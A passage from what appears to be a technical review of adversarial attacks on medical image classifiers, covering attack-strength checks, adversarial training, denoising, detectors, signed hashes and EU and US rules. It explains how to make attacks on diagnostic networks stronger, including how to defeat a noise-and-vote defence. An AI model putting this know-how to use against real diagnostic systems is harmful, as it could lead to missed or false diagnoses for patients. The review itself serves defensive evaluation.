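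A network with an accuracy that low can still have a good AUROC. The AUROC measures how often patients who have a given finding score higher for it than patients who don't, while top-$k$ accuracy depends on how different findings rank in the same patient. Suppose a network gives most patients 0.5 for infiltration, and gives 0.3 for hernia to patients with a hernia and 0.1 to everyone else. A threshold of 0.2 would detect every hernia, but hernia would rank below infiltration in most patients. Ghamizi and colleagues note that each finding has its own best threshold, yet they ranked the raw scores.

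The same effect could explain why the ChestX-ray14 network had a top-1 accuracy of 34.38% on attacked CheXpert images but only 3.31% on attacked PadChest images. If a network ranks one finding first on nearly every X-ray, its top-1 accuracy is roughly the share of X-rays with that label. Until someone publishes the networks' accuracy on clean images, the experiment supports the advice to test on several collections but not the ranking of the networks by robustness.

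### Weighting errors by clinical risk

Ghamizi and colleagues also tried to make the attack cause the most harmful errors. They counted how often each pair of findings occurs together in ChestX-ray14 and gave rare pairs a high weight. Infiltration, for example, often occurs with atelectasis but seldom with pneumothorax, so if the network's top finding was infiltration, PGD pushed its scores towards pneumothorax and other findings that rarely occur with infiltration. Their risk score is the sum of the scores after the attack, each multiplied by its weight.

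The risk scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.28, and the ChestX-ray14 network had the lowest score with each of the three losses tested. The paper describes this network as also the most robust by accuracy and AUROC, but its table shows higher top-3 accuracy for the PadChest network with every loss. It's unclear how much of the risk the attack added, because the paper doesn't give risk scores for unattacked X-rays. A network that gives every finding a low score would also look safe by this measure.

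Rarity is a doubtful measure of harm, because two findings that seldom occur together may need the same treatment, and two that often do may differ greatly in urgency. Ghamizi and colleagues mention similarity of treatment as another way to compare errors. A tester could also ask clinicians to weight each type of error directly. If a missed pneumothorax counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, an attack that hides 10 pneumothoraces scores 100, and one that causes 40 false alarms scores 40.

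### Checks for a weak attack

Researchers who test defences have the same problem, because a network can seem robust when the attack has merely failed. Many use a list of warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies it to a defended network:

| Check | What a strong attack should do | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
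| 1 step of PGD, then 40 | Leave less accuracy with more steps | 76.81%, then 44.83% |
| Transferred attack, then direct | Leave less when direct | 70.13%, then 44.83% |
| ε of 8, 16, 32 and 64 (all /255) | Leave less at each larger limit | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66%, 8.12% |
| A limit that covers the full pixel range | Leave nothing | 0% |
| 100,000 random perturbations of each image that PGD failed on | Leave no errors for chance to find | No new errors |

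Running the attack with a very large ε tests only the attack, since the altered image no longer has to look like the original. If every pixel can take any value, the attacker can replace a diseased retina with a healthy one. An attack that can't reduce accuracy to 0% then is faulty, unless the classifier gives the same answer for every image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, on which PGD failed this check. Accuracy under FGSM also differed greatly from accuracy under AutoAttack, both on that defence and on another, Feature Scatter.

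A check is useful only if researchers apply it strictly. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) states that accuracy should approach zero when the perturbation limit is large, then cites as evidence that accuracy falls much as it does with feature scattering. That similarity isn't reassuring, because feature scattering has warning signs itself.

To check whether an attack uses enough steps, the tester increases the number until accuracy stops falling. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), accuracy had levelled off between 500 and 1,000 steps. An attack should pass this check, but passing isn't enough, because accuracy can also level off when the attack gets stuck. Ghamizi and colleagues found a top-3 accuracy of about 30% with 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps and a limit of 0.5/255, but their attack failed the comparisons with larger limits and transferred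 images.

Restarting an attack or changing its loss function can free it when it is stuck. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports an attack with 100 restarts that uses the network's outputs to vary the starting points. The paper also includes an attack that rescales the network's scores to guard against vanishing gradients when the network is very confident.

AutoAttack combines several of these precautions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from four attacks with fixed settings:

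- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a margin loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs scores but no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 20 of 100 images correctly under each of two attacks, but only 8 images correctly under both. Its robust accuracy against the two attacks is 8%, although testing with either one alone would give 20%.

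The margin loss in the standard version of AutoAttack divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it doesn't work on a network with only two classes, such as "referable" and "not referable". The tester can substitute the plain margin loss from the section on fixed-limit attacks. AutoAttack also expects one correct class per image, so a network that reports 14 findings separately needs an adapted version.

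The defended network in the table passed all five checks under PGD, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy further, from 44.83% to 39.43%. AutoAttack can miss errors too. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the RobustBench leaderboard, which covers more than 120 defended networks and lists the best known accuracy for each beside the AutoAttack figure. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks with default settings is never enough to test a new defence, because the attacks' designers tuned them on older defences. The tester has to ask why an attack might fail on this network and change the attack to suit.

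### Random disturbances and worst cases

The probabilistic robustness that Zhang and colleagues prefer to a worst-case test is the chance that the classifier is right after a random disturbance:

$$R(x,\gamma) = P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \gamma$$

The tester chooses how to sample the disturbance $\delta$, for example as blur of varying strength, and $\gamma$ is its largest allowed size. If the classifier gets 999 of 1,000 disturbed versions of an image right, the image scores about 99.9%, but a worst-case test would count it as an error.

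Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 experiment used small microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes, so its numbers don't apply to fundus photographs or chest X-rays. A ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 90.68% had a probabilistic robustness of 40.20% under motion blur and 62.84% or 76.83% under brightness changes, depending on whether the images were made lighter or darker. The larger ResNet-50 did better under defocus blur (72.32% against 66.03%) but no better under changes in colour saturation.

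For an image that the classifier gets wrong even before it is altered, the formula gives a robustness near zero, because the answer remains wrong. But Zhang and colleagues also describe robustness as the chance that the prediction stays unchanged, which would give the same image a value near one. Their figures should therefore come with the clean accuracy, as they do in the paper.

Xu and colleagues apply 14 kinds of disturbance, such as noise, blur and tilt, to each image in a series of small steps. One of the 14, snow, is unlikely to affect X-rays. Their flip probability measures how often the prediction changes along the way, not whether it is correct. A classifier that calls every patient healthy has a flip probability of zero, so sensitivity and specificity need to be reported as well.

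Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials. If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 randomly disturbed versions of an image, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. That may be good enough for ordinary blur, if the test blur resembles what a hospital's cameras produce, but an attacker will search for the rare failures.

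### Whether people notice altered images

Human review might catch an attack that the classifier misses, and the mammography experiment in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* gives some idea of how often. Five breast radiologists were asked to say which of 436 mammograms were real, half of which a generative network had altered by inserting or removing cancerous tissue. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The clinician in the X-ray diffusion study had a different task, which was to give a diagnosis.

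Like accuracy, detection rates are misleading when the event is rare. The best reader caught 71% of the altered images and accepted 94% of the real ones. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, only about one in 85 of the images this reader flagged would be altered. After the readers studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, two of them caught more altered images, but one of these two also accepted fewer real images, 49% instead of 65%. The least experienced reader caught fewer altered images after training, 27% instead of 44%.

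The altered images changed the diagnosis model's answer in 251 of the 363 cases that it had classified correctly, or 69.1%. Many of the new answers may have been right, because an image with convincing cancerous tissue added to it should get a positive result. The readers had an easier task than readers in a busy clinic would, since they knew from the question that some images might be fake. A perturbation of one grey level would be far less visible to them.

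## Why these classifiers fail and what defences achieve

Undefended fundus and chest X-ray classifiers can fail after a change of one grey level or less. A different network design or kind of training might prevent this if the cause lies in the networks, but if it lies in the images, developers may have to rely more on detecting altered files.

### Texture, network size and similar images

Ma and colleagues attribute the classifiers' vulnerability to the texture of medical images and the size of the networks. To support the point about texture, they use saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss responds to each pixel. In some medical images, the sensitive area covers much more of the picture than in everyday photographs. They suggest that fine biological texture makes the network sensitive to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more pixels to exploit.

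An L∞ attack is more effective when the gradient is spread out, because one step raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If a gradient with a Euclidean length of 1 is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph, that sum is 388. If it is spread evenly over only 1% of them, the sum is 39, so the same ε raises the loss about a tenth as much. An L2 attack gains nothing from the spread, because its effect depends only on the Euclidean length. If texture is the cause, the gap between medical and everyday images should shrink under L2, but Ma and colleagues tested only L∞. They call texture a partial explanation, since some everyday photographs have complex textures too.

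Ma and colleagues put more weight on network size. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, medical images produce simple shapes and everyday photographs produce complex ones. They conclude that a network built for a thousand kinds of object is larger than a medical task needs, and that the excess makes the loss rise steeply around each image. They plotted the loss as they changed images in two directions at once, one taken from the classifier's own gradient and the other from surrogate models, by up to 8/255 each. The loss rises sharply around the medical images but stays almost flat around the everyday ones.

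The plots show that the medical classifiers are easy to attack but not why, because a loss that rises steeply after a small change is nearly a definition of vulnerability. The medical and everyday-photograph classifiers were apparently all ResNet-50s, so size alone can't explain the difference. The flat plots for everyday photographs may also be misleading, because they follow only two fixed directions from the original image. Carlini and Wagner's many-step search found errors about one grey level away from everyday photographs.

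The missing experiment would train small and large networks on both medical and everyday images, with the same number of classes, training images and pixels. It would then compare the smallest image changes that mislead networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images. If network size is the cause, the gap between medical and everyday images should narrow as the networks shrink. To test whether texture is the cause, the experimenter could smooth or add patterns that don't affect the label and retrain the same networks.

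*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared networks of differing complexity on medical images only. Among networks with ordinary training, the less complex ones were more robust, and in the paper's plots the larger networks placed images closer to the decision boundary. The paper recommends choosing the least complex of the networks that do equally well on unaltered images. These results suggest that network size affects robustness, but they don't show that it explains why medical images differ from everyday ones.

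Larger networks can be more robust than smaller ones after adversarial training, which the next part of this section explains. Dong and colleagues trained two networks this way on fundus photographs with four grades. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the large Wide-ResNet was 41.5% accurate and the lightweight MobileNetV2 was 24.2% accurate. The advice to choose a small network is therefore doubtful for developers who plan to use adversarial training.

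A third explanation is that the datasets themselves make medical classifiers easier to attack. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) measures label sharpness, which is roughly how similar two images can be and still have different labels. A retina with one microaneurysm looks almost the same as a healthy one, while natural images of different classes, such as cats and lorries, usually look very different. Medical datasets typically had sharper labels, and FGSM raised the loss more on datasets with sharper labels. This is a correlation across datasets that also differ in other ways, and it was measured with a one-step attack.

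Label sharpness alone probably can't explain why a classifier fails when each pixel changes by at most one grey level. Suppose a microaneurysm covers nine pixels and is 40 grey levels darker than the surrounding retina in all three colour channels. Removing it changes the photograph by about 0.8 in L2 norm, while changing every pixel by one grey level changes it by 1.5. A classifier that detects the microaneurysm must therefore react to some changes that are small in L2. But if a linear classifier used only those nine pixels, changing each by one grey level would have a fortieth of the effect of removing the microaneurysm. A network that fails at one grey level must be using many other pixels too.

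### Nonrobust features

Mouton and colleagues studied what a network can learn from such faint patterns. They call a feature nonrobust if it helps predict the correct label on ordinary images but a small adversarial perturbation can make it indicate another class. A bright exudate is a robust feature because a change of four grey levels does not remove it. A faint regularity in the pixel noise that is more common in X-rays with pneumonia would be nonrobust.

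Their experiment, which follows an earlier one on everyday images, trains a network on nonrobust features alone:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a class at random and use 100 steps of PGD, with a limit of 4/255, to make the network predict that class.
3. Give the altered image the randomly chosen label.
4. Train a new network from random weights on the altered images only.
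5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with many wrong labels. Even so, the new network reached a balanced accuracy of 81.62% on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. On microscope images of tissue in nine classes it reached 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. The altered images must therefore have carried useful information about the real classes in changes of at most 4/255. (Some of those changes may have added faint traces of visible features, so the figures could slightly overstate what nonrobust features contribute.)

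On this account, vulnerability is a by-product of ordinary training, which rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even one that an attacker can easily reverse. The same account may help explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images can learn the same patterns. But the study included no everyday photographs, so it doesn't show that medical classifiers depend on nonrobust features more than other classifiers do. Network size and image texture could still affect vulnerability by changing how many of these features a network learns.

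### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training tries to remove this dependence by training the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Dong and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The maximisation is a fixed-limit attack, usually PGD, on the current network. The minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. The software has to attack each batch afresh because old perturbations lose their effect as the parameters change. Mouton and colleagues estimate that training with ten steps of PGD takes about ten times as much computation.

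Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the network stops using nonrobust features. Suppose a classifier gets 85% of images right from visible lesions alone, and 92% when it also uses faint patterns. An attacker can reverse the faint patterns, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore them. Its accuracy on unaltered images then falls to 85%.

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy further when lesions are small. If an attack can change each pixel by up to eight grey levels, it can brighten a microaneurysm and darken the surrounding retina by eight levels each, which erases a dot with a contrast of 16. Training on such images would teach the network to report a lesion that is no longer visible. Developers should therefore compare the limit used in training with the contrast of the faintest lesions the classifier has to detect.

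Mouton and colleagues used a version of adversarial training called TRADES, whose loss has one term for errors on the clean image and another for the difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained networks kept balanced accuracies of 57% to 74% on the five datasets, while the networks trained on nonrobust features alone fell to 0%. On the pneumonia X-rays, the adversarially trained network scored 83.68% without an attack and 73.85% under attack.

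Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. On the tissue images, balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% with ordinary training to 76.08%. The adversarially trained networks were more accurate on images with blur, noise, compression and similar faults in four of the five datasets. On tissue images with such faults, they scored 45.78%, compared with 24.89% for the ordinary networks. The exception was the pneumonia set, so these results give no evidence of that benefit for chest X-rays.

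All these images were 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel X-ray to that size averages 1,024 original pixels into each new one, which removes most of the fine detail that the network or an attacker could use. The five datasets also included no retinal photographs. The results show that adversarial training can work on a medical task, but not how well it would protect a classifier that takes full-sized images.

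### Fundus photographs with adversarial training

Dong and colleagues included Messidor, a set of 1,200 fundus photographs, in their benchmark, using 960 for training and 240 for testing. They trained ResNet-18 networks against PGD at 8/255 and tested them with several attacks, including AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
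| Standard adversarial training | 58.8% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 25.4% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

*Accuracy on the two-class task under AutoAttack, from Dong and colleagues. MART is a version of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.*

Standard adversarial training reduced the number of correctly classified clean photographs from 171 to 141 out of 240. Dong and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is large for a screening tool.

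MART looks the most robust at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 55.0%. A network that gave nearly every photograph the more common label would produce similar figures. Sensitivity and specificity would show whether MART does this, but the benchmark's tables include only accuracy for these photographs.

The training set was also very small, and adversarial training usually needs more images than ordinary training. A larger set might reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In the four-grade task, the Wide-ResNet's clean accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 57.9%.

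Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, report a much better result, 99% accuracy on fundus photographs that are prone to attack. They used adversarial training and combined a network's features with older, hand-designed measures of texture and shape. They flipped and rotated 1,000 photographs to make 6,497. Unless they kept all copies of each photograph together when splitting the data, the test set contained near-duplicates of training images. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence that the defence would work on new patients.

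### Chest X-rays with several findings

Dong and colleagues used 10,000 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, trained networks to report all 14 findings, and attacked the networks with PGD.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| Adversarial, limit 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.517 | 0.304 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.531 | 0.355 |

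*AUROC, from Dong and colleagues.*

In this experiment, adversarial training slightly improved results on unaltered X-rays. Dong and colleagues think this happened because the small perturbations acted as extra training images. That is plausible with only 8,000 X-rays to learn from, but the network trained without adversarial examples was also a weak baseline. Bortsova and colleagues' networks, trained on far more images, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

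The protection is also limited. The network trained against changes of 8/255 still ranked patients worse than random guessing when attacked at that limit. When attacked at 4/255, both defended networks were close to random guessing.

Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, got a much better result on CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 X-rays. They trained DenseNet-121 to report six labels, using both clean and attacked images, and compared this adversarial training with pixel deflection. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image, so it needs no retraining.

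| Defence | Network used to make the attack | No attack | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The defended network | 0.876 | 0.807 |
| Adversarial training | An undefended DenseNet-121 | 0.876 | 0.853 |
| Pixel deflection | An undefended DenseNet-121 | 0.703 | 0.688 |

*Average AUROC, from Rao and colleagues. The undefended network had 0.878 without an attack.*

Adversarial training barely reduced performance on clean images and kept most of the AUROC under a direct attack. The larger dataset, the shorter list of labels and possibly a weaker attack may help explain why it did much better than in Dong and colleagues' test. PGD with momentum reduced the AUROC to 0.804 whether Rao and colleagues ran it on the defended network or transferred it from an undefended ResNet-50, so the direct attack probably missed some of the network's errors.

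Pixel deflection did worse in every respect, although its test was easier. Rao and colleagues call some of these attacks white-box, but the attacker had access only to the undefended network and did not account for the deflection. Their recommendation to combine the two defences has the same problem. They report that the combination beats adversarial training alone above a limit of 0.03, but they attacked adversarial training directly and tested the combination with images made on an undefended network.

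Another way to avoid losing accuracy on clean images is to give attacked images their own batch normalisation layers. These rescale the values inside a network using the average and spread of a group of images, which differ between attacked and clean images. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss of AUROC on chest X-rays when the network has separate layers for each kind of image. The networks also did well on 22,433 X-rays from another institution.

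The lack of a drop in clean accuracy on large datasets fits Rao and colleagues' result. But a clinic doesn't know which images are adversarial, so it must use one set of normalisation layers for all of them. A fair test must therefore measure clean and robust accuracy with the same set.

### Denoising and voting

Some defences leave the classifier as it is and clean its input. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, combine denoising with a vote among randomly altered copies:

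1. Make 10,000 copies of the image and add different random noise to each, for example by turning some pixels black or white.
2. Smooth each copy, for example with a median filter, which replaces every pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.
3. Run all the copies through the unchanged classifier and count the answers.
4. Return the commonest answer if it leads the next one by more than chance would explain. Otherwise, give no answer.

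The idea is that a perturbation pushes the image into a small pocket where the classifier is wrong, while most of the noisy copies land outside it. The method also returns a confidence score, called the Robust Metric:

$$RM=\frac{K\,(n_A-n_B)}{n}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $n$ the number of copies, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the counts for the two most common answers. If the classifier labels 7,000 of 10,000 copies as COVID-19, 2,000 as other pneumonia and 1,000 as normal, the score is 3 × (7,000 − 2,000) ÷ 10,000, or 1.5. For three-class tasks, Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor should recheck any result scoring below 1.

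The rule for giving no answer still allows an answer when the vote is close. With 10,000 copies and a significance level of 0.001, a split of about 5,170 to 4,830 is enough. The accompanying guarantee limits the chance of returning an answer other than the classifier's most likely one on noisy copies, but that most likely answer may itself be wrong.

A 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.6% to 0.0% on chest X-rays labelled COVID-19, other viral pneumonia or normal. With MedRDF, accuracy was 91.6% on unaltered X-rays and 91.2% on the attacked ones. However, Xu and colleagues state that for at least one experiment with this network, they made the attacked images on the ResNet-50 without MedRDF's noise, filter or vote. The 91.2% may therefore not show how well MedRDF resists an attack aimed at it.

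The results of that experiment suggest that the attack was not designed to overcome the defence. When more noise was used than Xu and colleagues finally chose, accuracy rose with the size of the attack's perturbation, from 77.4% with no attack to 84.8% at 8/255 and 89.4% at 16/255.

An attacker who knew about the defence would compute the gradient through the filter and average it over many noisy copies, as patch attacks average over random positions. With 100 copies and 20 steps, this takes 2,000 gradient computations per image, which is practical. Until someone runs that attack, the 91.2% measures only how well MedRDF removes perturbations designed for another system.

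Voting also depends on a classifier that tolerates noise. Without a filter, the AG-Sononet-16 network scored 28.2% on noisy X-rays, and the vote scored exactly the same under every attack. Voting over 10,000 copies took 3.8 seconds per image, but voting over 100 copies took 0.1 seconds and was nearly as accurate.

Xu and colleagues object to other defences, such as compression, because these can erase small lesions. A median filter with a 3-by-3-pixel window can also erase them, since it removes any isolated dot up to two pixels wide, which fills at most four of the nine positions. Xu and colleagues tested MedRDF on chest X-rays and skin images, so its effect on microaneurysms is unknown.

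### Adding attention blocks

*Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposes changing the network's design instead, by adding an attention block that gives some parts of the image more weight than others. The paper calls this a reliable way to increase robust accuracy, but its results are mixed. In a ResNet-50, the block helped on fundus photographs at larger perturbation limits, but for pneumothorax the network without it was one or two percentage points more accurate until the two tied at the largest limit. In an Inception-ResNet-v2, the block made the pneumothorax classifier clearly less robust.

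The units of the perturbation limit also need checking. Both ResNet-50 pneumothorax networks kept an accuracy of 80.5% at a limit of 0.32. On a 0 to 1 scale, that would be 82 grey levels, yet the perturbations were imperceptible. The networks probably received pixel values from 0 to 255, which would make the limit about a third of a grey level. A change that small would usually be lost when the image is saved as an 8-bit file.

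### Detecting an attack from internal features

A detector flags suspicious images so that the software can reject them or send them to a specialist. It doesn't try to correct the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues built several detectors from the values inside their classifiers. The simplest was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained to separate clean images from attacked ones using the 128 output values of the second-to-last dense layer.

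This deep-feature detector had an AUROC above 98% for all four attacks on fundus photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, and at least 99.97% on fundus photographs and chest X-rays. Another detector measures how densely clean training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the network's output space. Its AUROC exceeded 99% in every test. Detectors trained only on FGSM images or only on PGD images also recognised the other attacks, with a reported AUROC of 100%.

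Ma and colleagues explain this by which parts of the image influence the network. In their examples, the attack moved the network's attention from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. In everyday photographs, attention moved only to other relevant parts, such as from a cat's ear to its face. They also think that medical images normally activate only a small part of the network's internal maps, so a small distortion stands out.

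Two simpler explanations for the detector's performance should be tested. Attacks that keep raising the loss after the prediction has changed can produce extreme internal values in the classifier, so the detector may partly be detecting excessive confidence. On chest X-rays, it may also be detecting the predicted class. If nearly all the correctly classified X-rays were healthy, as the classifier's low AUROC suggests, then nearly all the attacked ones were classified as pneumothorax, and a detector could score well by flagging every image with that prediction. Testing the detector separately within each predicted class would rule this out.

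If attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms may be false, as with the radiologists who looked for altered mammograms. Testing a detector only against attacks that were not designed to evade it does not show that it is secure.

### Hashing at capture and human review

Hashing detects changes to an image file even when the image looks normal. A cryptographic hash turns the file into a short string of digits, and changing a single pixel by one grey level gives a different string. The camera or X-ray machine computes the hash at capture and signs it with a secret key. Before reading the image, the classifier's software recomputes the hash and compares the two. Without the signature, an attacker who could replace both the file and the hash would pass the check.

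| Attack | Signed hash | A person looking at the image |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation of the stored file | Stops it | Usually misses it |
| Patch pasted into the stored file | Stops it | Should notice it |
| Patch on the camera lens | Misses it | Should notice it |
| Slight tilt of the camera | Misses it | Usually accepts it |
| Small change to the network's input after the check | Misses it | Usually misses it |

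A hash also can't stop a dishonest clinic from taking ten genuine photographs of the same eye and sending the one that gets the answer it wants. It can cause false alarms too, because the hash no longer matches if an archive compresses or resizes the image. The software therefore has to check the original file and do any resizing itself.

Human reviewers can look for signs of tampering or make a fresh diagnosis. A specialist who reads every image before seeing the classifier's answer can catch a wrong answer however the attacker produced it, as long as the disease is still visible. However, reading every image uses up much of the time the classifier was meant to save. Reviewing only the positive results takes less time and can catch false alarms, but it misses every attack that hides disease from the classifier.

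### Requirements in the European Union and the United States

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for inputs designed to make the model err, which the article explicitly calls adversarial examples. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no perturbation limit or minimum robust accuracy.

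Diagnostic software is generally high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

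Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered new applications for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, provide updates, and list the device's software components. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

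The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in June 2025, recommends that manufacturers send the agency a threat model, a security risk assessment and test results, including attempts to break into the device. The guidance sets no minimum for robust accuracy and isn't binding, although the law behind it is. A separate draft on devices with AI, which the agency published in January 2025, lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats manufacturers should consider.
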